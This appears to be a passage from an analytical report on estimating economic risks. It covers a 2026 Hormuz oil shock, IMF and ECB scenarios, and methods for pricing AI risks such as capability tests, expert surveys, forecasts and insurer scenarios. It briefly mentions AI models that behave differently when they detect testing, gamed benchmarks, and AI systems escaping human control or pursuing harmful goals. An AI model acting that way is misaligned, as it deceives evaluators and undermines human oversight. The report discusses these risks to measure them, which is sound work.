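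Caldara and Iacoviello estimate the effect on the US economy with a vector autoregression, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its own recent values and those of the others. It has eight variables, including the index, business investment, hours worked, share prices and the oil price, and uses quarterly data from 1986 to 2019. A surprise is any difference between the index's actual value in a quarter and the value the equations predict. After a surprise about as large as the average of the top tenth, business investment is usually down 1.5% after about a year, before it starts to recover, and hours worked fall by 0.6%. In a version that includes GDP, output drops by 0.3% over the first year, or about $90 billion in an economy of $30 trillion.

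The method assumes that when the index and the economy move in the same quarter, geopolitics caused the shared movement. That seems reasonable, since wars seldom begin because American firms have recently cut investment, and economic and financial data did not help to predict the index. Threats harmed the economy even when no violence followed.

The oil price fell after a typical rise in the index, a result that would have misled anyone who applied it to the Gulf in March 2026. Many of the spikes since 1985 came from terrorist attacks and crises that frightened investors without disrupting much of the oil supply, so the average effect has the wrong sign for a blockade of the world's main oil route.

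### Growth-at-risk

A finance minister usually wants to know both what growth will be on average and how low it could fall in a bad year. Growth-at-risk estimates the second. A 5th-percentile forecast of -2% means the model gives a one-in-twenty chance that growth will be -2% or lower.

Economists estimate the 5th percentile of growth with quantile regression. An ordinary regression estimates the average outcome by fitting the line through past data that minimises the sum of squared misses. A quantile regression for the 5th percentile minimises a different total penalty. If *u* is actual growth minus the forecast, the penalty is 0.05*u* when growth is higher than the forecast and -0.95*u* when it is lower. A miss on the low side is therefore penalised 19 times as heavily as an equal miss on the high side, which pushes the line down until only about 5% of past outcomes lie below it. Moving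 the line any higher would increase the penalties for the few outcomes below it by more than it would reduce the penalties for the many above.

Caldara and Iacoviello ran a regression of this kind for the 10th percentile of growth, using yearly data for 26 countries from 1900 to 2019. When a country's own risk index rose by one standard deviation (roughly a typical movement), its growth the following year was 0.35 percentage points lower on average, which could not be reliably distinguished from zero. The 10th percentile was 1.4 points lower, a statistically significant effect. Suppose a country expects growth of 2.5%, with a one-in-ten chance of -1% or worse. After such a rise in tension, its average forecast would slip only to about 2.2%, but it would have a one-in-ten chance of -2.4% or worse.

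The best outcomes did not get worse and may have improved slightly. War ruins some economies and speeds up others, as the Second World War did in Germany and the US respectively, so the average hides large differences. In a related test, a rise of one standard deviation in a country's index raised the chance of an economic disaster beginning that year from about 2% to about 9%.

A percentile forecast marks a threshold but doesn't show how far below it growth might fall. Two countries can share a 5th-percentile forecast of -2% even if the worst plausible year is -3% in one and -15% in the other. The forecast also relies on few observations of very low growth. US data from 1985 to 2019 cover 140 quarters, so only seven fall in the worst 5%, and several of those come from the 2008 financial crisis. Going back to 1900 and adding countries gives many more bad years, but a large share of them come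 from the two world wars. Once Caldara and Iacoviello accounted for those wars separately, the global index no longer predicted economic disasters reliably, although countries' own indices still did.

### The IMF's scenarios of 2026

Scenario forecasts estimate what will happen under a specific condition, such as the strait staying closed all year. The forecaster assumes a path for oil prices and financial conditions, then uses a model of the world economy to calculate growth and inflation. The forecaster does not have to give the scenario a probability, which helps when it depends mainly on how long a war lasts, because that is hard to predict.

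The table compares the three scenarios the IMF published on 14 April with its October forecast. The April oil prices come from Newsquawk's *IMF World Economy Outlook*, and most of the assumptions come from the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026).

| Forecast | Main assumption | Average oil price in 2026 | World growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April, reference | Short war, energy prices up 19% | $82 | 3.1% |
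| April, adverse | Disruption and tighter credit all year | $100 | 2.5% |
| April, severe | More damage to energy infrastructure | $110 | About 2% |
| October | Oil price eases in 2027 | $95.74 | 3.1% |

The April edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) put 2026 inflation at 4.4% in its reference scenario and 5.4% in its adverse one. In the severe scenario, inflation passed 6% by 2027, and emerging and developing economies suffered almost twice as much as advanced ones. The Morning's *Projections* (2026) reported that oil rose further in that scenario, to $125 in 2027.

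The IMF had used the mildest of the three scenarios as its main forecast. TELS Global's *The IMF's "adverse scenario" looks increasingly likely* reports that Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, said minutes after the release that the forecast might already be out of date. A minister who put the 3.1% into a budget that afternoon would have been using a figure that Gourinchas already doubted.

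By October, oil prices looked much closer to the adverse scenario. The October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) assumed an average price of $95.74 for 2026 and $87.39 for 2027. Yet the 2026 growth forecast was again 3.1%, up 0.1 points from the previous forecast but below 2025's growth of 3.5%, according to Al-Monitor's *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of 'split' outlook* (2026). In April's scenarios, growth was 0.6 points lower with oil at $100 than at $82. The October price is about three-quarters of the way between those two prices, which would imply growth of about 2.6%.

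Part of the gap arises because the adverse scenario also included tighter credit and higher inflation expectations, so oil alone would not have caused the full 0.6-point loss. The resilience of advanced economies, which Al-Monitor mentions, may explain some of the rest. The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) adds that governments had steadied energy markets by drawing on their petroleum reserves, and that optimism about AI had supported investment and growth. If the ECB is right, a technology boom with its own risks helped the world cope with a geopolitical shock.

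Some of the damage may also have moved into 2027. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) projected that growth would pick up to 3.2% that year. By October, the IMF expected economies to slow in 2027 instead, according to *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026).

### From lost oil to bad loans

Central banks also need to know how an oil shock will affect the banks they supervise. Together, two ECB analyses from 2026 trace such a shock from the loss of oil supply, through prices and output, to banks' losses.

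The crisis in the Middle East took about 20% of the world's oil supply off the market, according to *ΕΚΤ* (Χαλδούπης, 2026), a Greek news report on the second of these analyses. The price of oil rose by about 80%, from roughly $70 a barrel before the war to a high of $126. This rise was larger than the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 but smaller than the one after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, according to *Higher oil prices from the war in the Middle East* (Gareis, 2026).

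To estimate the effect on output, Gareis used a narrower measure of geopolitical shocks than Caldara and Iacoviello's index. Gareis's measure counts changes in oil futures prices only on days when press coverage of geopolitical threats to oil supply jumps, so it leaves out most terrorist attacks and diplomatic crises. In data from 1985 to 2023, a shock that immediately raised the oil price by 10% reduced euro area growth by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points in each of the next three years.

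Gareis fed the actual and expected path of prices into the model and estimated a first-year loss of about 0.4 points, or about €65 billion in a euro area economy of roughly €16 trillion. Multiplying the rule of thumb by eight, to match the price rise of about 80%, would give a loss of 1.6 to 2.4 points, at least four times as large. Gareis used the price path because the rule of thumb describes a sudden shock, whereas the effect in 2026 was likely to build up gradually, and a peak that lasts a few days does less harm than a year at the same price.

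Even this figure could be too high or too low. The euro area uses much less oil per euro of output than it did in the early 1990s, so an estimate based on the whole period since 1985 may be too high. But the model does not fully capture broken supply chains or trouble in the gas market, which could make the estimate too low.

Pancaro (2026) examined the last step, the effect on banks, in *The effects of oil supply shocks on corporate resilience, bank asset quality*, in Box 5 of the ECB's November review. Higher energy costs first reduce the profits of firms that cannot pass them on to customers. Some of these firms then default on their loans, and defaults peak about a year after the shock. Transport and storage companies suffer most, followed by wholesalers and retailers. According to Χαλδούπης, the share of bank loans that have gone bad hardly changes in the first year, but it is about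 0.4 percentage points higher after two years and 0.64 points higher after three. A bank with €100 billion of loans would then have €640 million more in bad loans. If it eventually recovered 60% of that, it would lose about €256 million.

The war began in late February 2026. With the same delays, defaults would peak in early 2027, and bad loans would still be rising in early 2029. Healthy balance sheets in November 2026 are therefore little evidence that the banks have escaped the war's effects.

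Supervisors who watch only totals can also miss the firms in trouble. Cyprus Mail's *energy price shock curbed bank lending ecb study finds* (2026) describes research on Denmark in which a large rise in energy prices changed which firms could borrow, even though total lending stayed fairly stable.

The weakest part of the estimate is its size. Pancaro's default figures are for a shock of one standard deviation, which in this model is an unexpected fall of 0.5% in world oil supply, and the bad-loan figures appear to be for the same shock. A loss of 20% is 40 times as large. Multiplying 0.64 points by 40 would add almost 26 points to the bad-loan ratio, so more than a quarter of all loans would go bad. By comparison, the euro area's ratio stayed below 10% even after the debt crisis of the early 2010s, and the ECB's review described the banks as well placed to absorb shocks.

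Straight-line scaling fails here partly because reserves and pipelines that avoid the strait replaced some of the lost oil. But scaling can also understate the harm from large shocks. Gareis cites research by Brignone and colleagues in which big geopolitical shocks raised uncertainty and financial stress disproportionately. The ECB's work is therefore a good guide to which firms will struggle and when, but it is poor at predicting how much a shock as large as Hormuz will cost.

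### A fall in AI share prices

The same tools work for at least one technology risk, a crash in the shares of AI companies, because markets have crashed before. An economist can run a quantile regression of growth on share valuations and borrowing, or assume that share prices fall by a given amount and calculate the effects.

The dot-com crash is the obvious model for another fall in share prices. The Nasdaq collapsed, the S&P 500 index of large US companies lost nearly half its value between 2000 and 2002, and US growth slowed from about 4% in 2000 to about 1% in 2001. Suppose a country's households own shares worth one and a half times its yearly GDP, and share prices again fall by half. Households would lose wealth equal to 75% of GDP. Economists often estimate that people cut their yearly spending by two to five cents for each dollar of share wealth they lose, so spending would fall by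 1.5% to 3.75% of GDP, not counting the data centres that companies would no longer build.

Such a wide range is typical, and other crashes widen it further. US shares fell by more than 20% on a single day in October 1987 without causing a recession, while the crash of 1929 came at the start of the Great Depression. The aftermath depended heavily on who had borrowed and how the authorities responded.

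2026 differs from 2000 on both counts. Most dot-com companies raised money by selling shares, although telecoms firms borrowed heavily. The ECB reports that AI firms are taking on more debt and that circular financing makes it hard to judge real demand for their products. In a circular deal, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company, which then spends the money on the chip maker's products. Banks have little direct exposure to AI shares, but they are closely linked to investment funds and other firms that have more.

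The authorities may also have less room to help. The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001. In late 2026, major central banks were raising rates because energy prices had pushed up inflation. They could still cut rates in a crash, but they would have to accept more inflation.

The dot-com record therefore gives a fair estimate of the initial fall in household spending and a much rougher estimate of the effects that would follow. Anyone estimating the effects of an AI-led attack on the payment system has far less evidence to use.

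### The closure that planners left out

Planners had the tools to estimate an oil shock long before 2026, but they did not always apply them to the one that occurred. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* describes two major exercises, in 2007 and 2022, in which energy experts considered a full closure and decided not to model it.

SAFE, a US non-profit organisation, ran the exercise in 2007. Sam Ori, who worked on it, recalled that the idea of including a closure "was laughed out of the room" because the others thought it was not credible and would look alarmist. The 2022 exercise was run by a task force led by representatives of countries in the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates its members' emergency oil reserves. The task force wanted to know how best to distribute those reserves in a crisis. Landon Derentz, then a member from the US Department of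 Energy, said it left out a full closure because one had never happened and would have required a global response beyond anything the IEA could coordinate.

Leaving out an event because planners could not cope with it is worse than leaving it out because they think it too unlikely, since it removes the largest losses from the calculation precisely because they are large. Planners who dismiss an event as too unlikely have at least judged its probability, even if wrongly. Axios compares the blind spot to economist Martin Weitzman's "dismal theorem", on how extreme and unlikely outcomes can overwhelm conventional analysis.

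The IEA disputes that it overlooked the danger. A spokesperson and a former senior official told Axios that the agency had long considered the risk of a closed strait in its emergency planning, including in 2019. Derentz replied that the 2022 task force was a separate exercise about how countries could use the reserves they already had. Both accounts can be true, since the agency could have considered the risk for years without the task force ever calculating what a closure would require.

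According to Derentz, armed forces had modelled conflict around the strait extensively, but usually separately from energy planners and economists. Other parts of the same governments therefore had some of the knowledge that the economists lacked, and it might have changed the economists' view of what was credible, particularly as weapons changed. The energy expert Daniel Yergin, who took part in the 2007 exercise, pointed out that the exercise came before drones, and that a cheap drone can now badly damage a very large tanker.

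The 2007 exercise was also a poor guide to prices. In its scenario, a disruption smaller than a full closure pushed oil to $165 a barrel over a year, or roughly $260 in 2026 dollars, since US consumer prices have risen by about 60%. Two months into the real closure, oil cost about $100, and it reached $126 soon afterwards. Ori warned at that stage that opinions would change if the closure lasted another three months. The ECB had also prepared for higher prices, with a severe scenario in which oil peaked at $145, according to bne IntelliNews' *ECB warns Iran war energy shock could force rate adjustment*.

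The feared surge does not seem to have come after May. On 27 July, Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) explained in *Energy shock*, on the ECB's blog, why oil and gas prices had risen less than expected. The IMF's October assumption of a $95.74 average for the year also suggests that the surge did not come. Since oil cost roughly $70 in January and February, that figure implies an average of about $100 from March to December, which is expensive but well below $165 even without adjusting for inflation.

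So the experts of 2007 underestimated the chance of a closure and probably overestimated its effect on prices. Axios notes that the US economy depends far less on oil than it used to, and that the country is now the world's largest producer of oil and gas. The 2022 task force, which was planning how to distribute oil from emergency stocks, had thought a full closure too big for the IEA to handle, yet those stocks did much to soften the closure four years later. A rough estimate of the closure, even one that put the price of oil far too high, might have shown ministers that larger reserves were worth paying for.

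Between 1973 and the Hormuz shock, embargoes, revolutions and wars interrupted oil supplies from the region several times, and economists had good data on each interruption. They had no data on a full closure of the strait, because there had never been one. The most severe form of a well-studied kind of shock can therefore be almost as far outside the historical record as the misuse of Mythos.

### Signs that an estimate has gone too far

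Someone reading an estimate of a familiar shock can look for several warning signs, most of which were visible in 2026 or earlier:

- Planners cut a scenario because their audience would not find it credible. In every later calculation, the missing scenario then has a probability of zero, which few of them would have defended if someone had asked.
- Planners left out an event because it was too big for their own institution. They should instead pass it to a body with wider powers, along with a rough figure for the loss.
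- The relationship comes from much smaller shocks. It helps to divide the size of the shock in question by the size of the shocks behind the estimate. When the answer is 40, as it was for Hormuz and the ECB's bank figures, the estimate can show the direction and timing of the damage but hardly its size.
- The record mixes different kinds of event. The oil price fell after the typical geopolitical shock and rose after this one, so an analyst should check which past events resemble the case at hand before using their average.
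- Military and economic planners worked apart. The IMF's April scenarios differed mainly in how long the disruption would last and how much energy infrastructure the war would damage, and defence staffs know more about both than economists do.
- The estimate depends on a cushion that is running out. In November the ECB expected the protection from strategic oil reserves to fade. A model fitted to the moderate prices of summer 2026 would understate the effect of a second closure that began with less oil in storage.

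## Estimating technology risks that have little or no record

Analysts who estimate an oil shock can start from decades of data on prices, output and loan defaults. They have to use substitutes for such data when they estimate the cost of an AI-led attack on the payment system, or of an AI system that escapes human control. The main substitutes are tests of what AI models can do, surveys of experts, the records of forecasters, and hypothetical disasters to which insurers assign a probability and a cost.

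### What capability tests measure

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, almost everything officials knew about the model came from capability tests. A tester gives a model a task, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and records whether the model succeeds. AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute run these tests before a model's release. The tests provide evidence faster than any other source, and can show within days that a new model does something its predecessor could not, long before any criminal has tried it.

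Test results describe the model, however, and losses also depend on attackers and their targets. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats dangerous capabilities as hazards, the safety-engineering term for potential sources of harm that may never cause any. A model that knows biology well can help with medical research or with a weapon, depending on who uses it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* and came to a similar view. They consider test results most useful as signs that a capability exists, and a poor guide to how likely people are to use it or how much damage they would do.

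Tests can also mismeasure the capability itself. Workshop participants worried that models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, that developers can game well-known benchmarks, and that a benchmark is no longer informative once the leading models all score near the maximum. Jackson and colleagues welcomed a move towards more realistic, open-ended exercises, such as the AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are mock computer networks for practising attacks.

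An uplift study compares what people achieve with a model and without one. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes one that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2024. Teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack, and access to a language model made little difference to how viable their plans were. That was reassuring about the models of the time, but the leading models have improved a great deal since. Such studies have to be repeated for each generation of models, which is slow and expensive with human subjects.

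### From a test score to a loss

Jackson and colleagues summarise a method that Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025 for using a model's test scores to estimate losses. Analysts choose a specific scenario and split it into parts: how often people attempt the attack, how likely each step is to succeed, and how much loss a successful attack causes. They use past data to set a starting value for each part. Experts then estimate, as a range, how much a model with a given test score would change each value. A computer repeatedly draws random numbers from these ranges to produce a range of yearly losses.

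Suppose criminals attempt a certain fraud against banks 1,000 times a year. Each attempt has five steps, and each step succeeds half the time, so about 3% of attempts succeed, or 31 a year. At £2 million each, the banks lose about £62 million. Then suppose a new AI model doubles the number of attempts and raises the success rate of each step to 60%. About 156 attempts succeed, and the loss rises to £311 million, five times as much, although no single input has more than doubled. But if the banks then fix the weakness behind one step, so that it succeeds only 10% of the time, the loss falls to £52 million, less than before the model. A tester who looked only at the model would record the same improvement whether or not the banks had fixed the weakness.

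The arithmetic assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. Most current risk models make the same assumption, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at one step of a fraud is probably good at the next. In the extreme case, where all five steps always succeed or fail together, half of the original attempts would succeed instead of 3%. Estimating these dependencies takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs of inputs to consider.

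The starting values are also becoming harder to find. As criminals build AI into their ordinary work, investigators will struggle to tell what the same attacks would have cost without it. Public databases of software vulnerabilities do not usually record whether AI played a part. Loss of control has no history of losses, so experts have to supply nearly every number.

### What 272 experts expect

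In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) collected such judgements from 272 people in 37 countries who work on the harms of AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

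The survey covered 24 types of risk, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated only the types they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to 2030. An expert who expected moderate harm but feared a disaster might put 60 points on the middle level, 30 on the next and 10 on the top one. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or damage to society on the scale of a global collapse of democracy.

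The experts on average put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming governments and companies carried on as before. The highest estimates were 21.5% for AI models with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. With "pragmatic" precautions, both fell to about 12%, but none of the 24 fell below 5%. They also placed finance among the three most vulnerable sectors, along with information and national security.

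A 10% chance over five years is equivalent to about 2.1% a year, and a 21.5% chance to about 4.7% a year. These probabilities are high for a finance ministry used to planning for one-in-a-hundred-year events, so it matters how reliable they are.

Adding these probabilities together would be a mistake. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they always occurred together. The categories overlap, since an AI-designed bioweapon could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability and warn against inferring a high one.

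The averages also hide much disagreement. If one expert in five puts the chance of catastrophe at 50% and the others put it at 1%, the average is 10.8%, which none of them believes. Saeri and colleagues found that experts differed most over the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical rate, such as AI systems with the wrong goals, than about cybercrime, for which some historical rates exist.

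The panel may have been more worried than AI experts in general. Some members nominated themselves through a public form, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk are probably more concerned about it than those who don't. Each member also rated their own specialism, which people tend to think important. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth when the whole panel chose its top concerns from the full list.

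The fall from about 21% to 12% is weak evidence of what precautions would achieve, because Saeri and colleagues described the precautions in a single sentence and different experts may have had very different policies in mind.

### How large is a catastrophe?

The survey's $100 billion financial threshold for a catastrophe is less than 0.1% of the roughly $120 trillion the world economy produces each year. In April 2026, the IMF's scenarios for a short and a longer war in the Gulf differed by 0.6 percentage points of world growth, or about $700 billion, which is seven times that threshold. An expert could therefore give an AI catastrophe a 20% chance while expecting it to do much less economic damage than the IMF projected for a longer closure of the Strait of Hormuz.

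The threshold was originally $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test because some of the risks already caused more than $10 billion in damage each year. The change left a gap in the scale, because the level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion. An expert who expected a loss of $50 billion had to round up or down. Anyone who added up losses over the whole five years could also reach $100 billion with $20 billion a year, which is closer to steady losses from fraud than to a sudden disaster.

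The threshold for deaths is far more demanding. US government departments typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths equate to over $10 trillion, or a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent, and that experts may have imagined different routes to catastrophe. The 21% for weapons and cyberattacks could therefore reflect mostly expensive cybercrime, mostly mass killing, or a mixture. A government would prepare for these very differently, and the average does not show which the experts feared.

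The survey is more useful for comparing one AI risk with another, because the experts rated all 24 on the same imperfect scale. It is a weak basis for comparing AI with war or energy shocks, which they did not rate.

### Forecasters and their records

Unlike most experts, superforecasters have records that anyone can check, and those records show unusual accuracy in predicting political and economic events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought them together with subject experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where the two groups spent months trying to persuade each other. The debate did little to bring their estimates closer together. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4%.

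Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01% to 0.35%, but an event had to kill around 800 million people to count. These estimates are much lower than those in the Delphi study, partly because the two defined "catastrophe" so differently. California's law on frontier AI sets a far lower threshold than either.

| Source | Deaths | Financial loss |
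|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million | More than $100 billion |
| 2022 tournament | About 800 million | None |

According to Saeri and colleagues, the panel's answers were within a factor of ten of estimates from forecasting platforms. That is reasonable agreement for such a difficult subject, but one group could still estimate a risk at 20% and the other at 2%.

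The tournament also included questions about AI progress, some of which now have answers. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found the same pattern in forecasts covering the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set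 of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Forecasters have sometimes predicted AI progress accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the 2025 score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The clearest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, where forecasters expected a score of 62% and the best model achieved 82%. AI's hacking ability would alarm finance ministers a few months later.

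People can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its harm, so the second claim needs separate evidence. The chance that a dangerous capability causes a catastrophe by 2030 is the chance that the capability exists by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it exists. Suppose a forecaster in 2022 put the first at 20% and the second at 5%, for a total of 1%. If the capability arrives in 2026, the first probability becomes 100% and the total rises to 5%, provided the second stays the same.

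The second number may well change, because it depends on criminals, safeguards and repairs, and faster progress also helps defenders. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. If experience with the new capability reduced the second number from 5% to 1%, the forecaster's original total would be right again, although the reasoning behind it would still be wrong.

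The record of forecasts that were too slow is a good reason to revisit old estimates, and probably to raise the near-term ones, but it does not show how much to raise them. Finding out whether forecasters underestimated harm would require scoring their predictions of harm, such as yearly losses from cybercrime, rather than their predictions of revenue or mathematics scores.

### Scenarios priced by insurers

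Tests, surveys and forecasts all concern dangers that somebody has already thought of. Carpenter and colleagues worry more about the dangers nobody has thought of. They divide possible disasters into those people have observed, those people have imagined but not seen, and those nobody has imagined. An analyst who studies only the observed ones makes the mistake that the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, which is to believe that nothing can be worse than the worst event on record. The energy planners made this mistake when they left out a full closure of Hormuz partly because it had never happened.

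Dark speculation is a proposed method for identifying disasters that no one has yet imagined and estimating their risk. A team writes a detailed account of a catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the specialists who price risks for insurers, then estimates how often such an event would happen and how much it would cost. An agency adds the result to its running estimate of the total risk, publishes the account and the numbers, and commissions another account.

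The US government already does something similar for terrorism. Under its terrorism insurance programme, it asked insurers to imagine that a car bomb had exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023. In this scenario, the bomb contained 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium, and the wind carried the caesium about 10 kilometres north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from damaged property, interrupted business and injured workers.

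No such attack has happened anywhere, but the details allowed the insurers to estimate its cost by looking up which buildings and workers they covered in the area. If they had been asked only about "a terrorist attack in Atlanta", they would have had to guess. A useful scenario for an AI-led attack on payments would likewise need to specify which system fails, for how many days, and whether the backups work.

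The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only half of the method, however. The US authorities assumed the explosion would happen and asked mainly how large the losses would be, so insurers did not have to estimate how often such bombs go off. With AI, experts usually disagree most about frequency, and the exercise provides no evidence that underwriters are good at estimating it.

Separating the writers from the underwriters is meant to keep alarm from inflating the estimates. Someone who has spent weeks writing a convincing disaster scenario may come to think it likely. An underwriter who has not can accept that the story makes sense and still give it a probability close to zero. If the underwriters are as frightened as the writers, the safeguard fails, and a single inflated estimate could push the total above the level at which a regulator would ban or delay a technology. Carpenter and colleagues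 calculate that this is most likely in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

To combine frequency and cost, they start from a standard insurance model called the compound Poisson process. It treats disasters as arriving at random, at a constant average rate, with a separate random loss for each:

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

Here *X*(*t*) is the total loss over *t* years, *n* is the number of disasters in that time, and each *Z* is the loss from one disaster. The expected yearly loss is the average number of disasters a year, λ, multiplied by the average loss per disaster, ξ. If there is one disaster a century on average and the average loss is £100 billion, the expected yearly loss is 0.01 × £100 billion, or £1 billion.

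The same model can be used to calculate the error from not speculating. If an analyst who never writes scenarios still picked up 30% of this danger from general reading, their estimate would be £0.3 billion, which is £0.7 billion too low. An analyst who picked up none of it would in effect estimate the danger at zero.

### A range of 1,250 to one

The method still leaves very wide ranges. Suppose underwriters estimate the risk of an AI-led attack that stops a country's payments. Their lowest estimate is one attack in 1,000 years (0.001 a year), and their highest is one in 20 years (0.05 a year). Their estimates of the average loss per attack range from £20 billion to £500 billion. The table shows the expected yearly loss for each combination.

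| Events per year | Average loss of £20 billion | Average loss of £500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | £0.02 billion | £0.5 billion |
| 0.05 | £1 billion | £25 billion |

The frequencies differ by a factor of 50 and the losses by a factor of 25, so the highest result is 1,250 times the lowest.

Even a correct average yearly loss would describe the danger poorly. With 0.05 events a year, about 95% of years bring no loss, but a single event brings a loss of perhaps £500 billion. If losses follow an exponential distribution, the simplest case that Carpenter and colleagues consider, the standard deviation of the yearly loss is £500 billion × √(2 × 0.05), or about £158 billion, which is more than six times the average of £25 billion.

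An obvious objection, which Kay and King made to probabilities in general, is that such numbers give false precision. A minister who reads "£25 billion a year" in a briefing may not realise that the figure is one guess multiplied by another. Involving professional underwriters could make this worse, because people associate them with car and house insurance, where prices are based on millions of past claims.

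Carpenter and colleagues accept much of this. They write that there is "no reality check" on the underwriters' figures until a catastrophe happens, and they do not claim to eliminate deep uncertainty. They treat the underwriters' mistakes as random errors, which leave the average estimate unchanged but widen the range around it. An agency following their method would therefore publish a wide range rather than a single figure. They also warn against simple rules, such as imposing the strictest regulation because someone has imagined a world-ending catastrophe.

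The reply works if the errors are random. Underwriters who read the same news and use the same software may all be wrong in the same direction, and a wider range around a biased average could still miss the true value. Carpenter and colleagues also note that analysts who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident and forget disasters nobody has imagined. Publishing the scenarios is also dangerous because criminals can read them, and an AI system with harmful goals might choose an attack that is not on the list. Keeping some scenarios secret would reduce that danger, but fewer people could then check them.

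Even so, the exercise can be useful when the final number is not, because it shows where the disagreement lies. In the example, agreeing on the average loss would leave a 50-fold range and agreeing on the frequency would leave a 25-fold range, so an extra month of work would probably be better spent on frequency. A detailed scenario also shows where someone could have stopped the disaster. If every version of the payment scenario becomes expensive on the third day without backups, a ministry can see the value of having backups running by then, even if it doesn't know how often attacks will succeed.

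### The first data on AI-assisted attacks

For cyberattacks, a real record began to form in the autumn of 2026. In its annual review, published on 3 November, the NCSC judged that AI malware was likely to hit UK infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026). The review's chapter on AI, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026), describes it as "highly likely" that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" refers to a band of probabilities. But when the review came out, experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities.

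Three weeks later, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers were combining cheap AI models with software that security professionals had designed to test their own defences. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission in October.

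According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new types of weakness, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of these attacks. AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. In terms of the bank fraud example, it had mainly increased the number of attempts and the chance of finding an existing weakness, and well-run organisations could still protect themselves. This supports a higher estimate of how often familiar losses occur, but it is only weak evidence about an attack that stops a country's payments.

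Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose nearly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the reports do not establish how many would have happened without it. A single break-in at a shared supplier could also lead dozens of its customers to file reports, so the number of separate attacks may have grown less than the number of reports.

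Early data of this kind probably overrepresent clumsy attacks. The NCSC said that current tools are noisy and therefore easy to detect, but that future ones might not be. If attackers switched to quieter tools, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the damage increased, and an analyst who relied on the count would wrongly conclude that the threat was shrinking.

The ECB's November review included a special feature on the subject, "Decoding the cyber-AI nexus". In the foreword, the ECB notes that companies and public authorities depend heavily on a small group of outside technology suppliers, which adds to the danger from cyberattacks. An attack on one of those suppliers could hit many banks on the same day. The basic Poisson model doesn't account for this because it assumes that disasters are independent of one another. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and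 expect real attacks to come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new way to break into systems.

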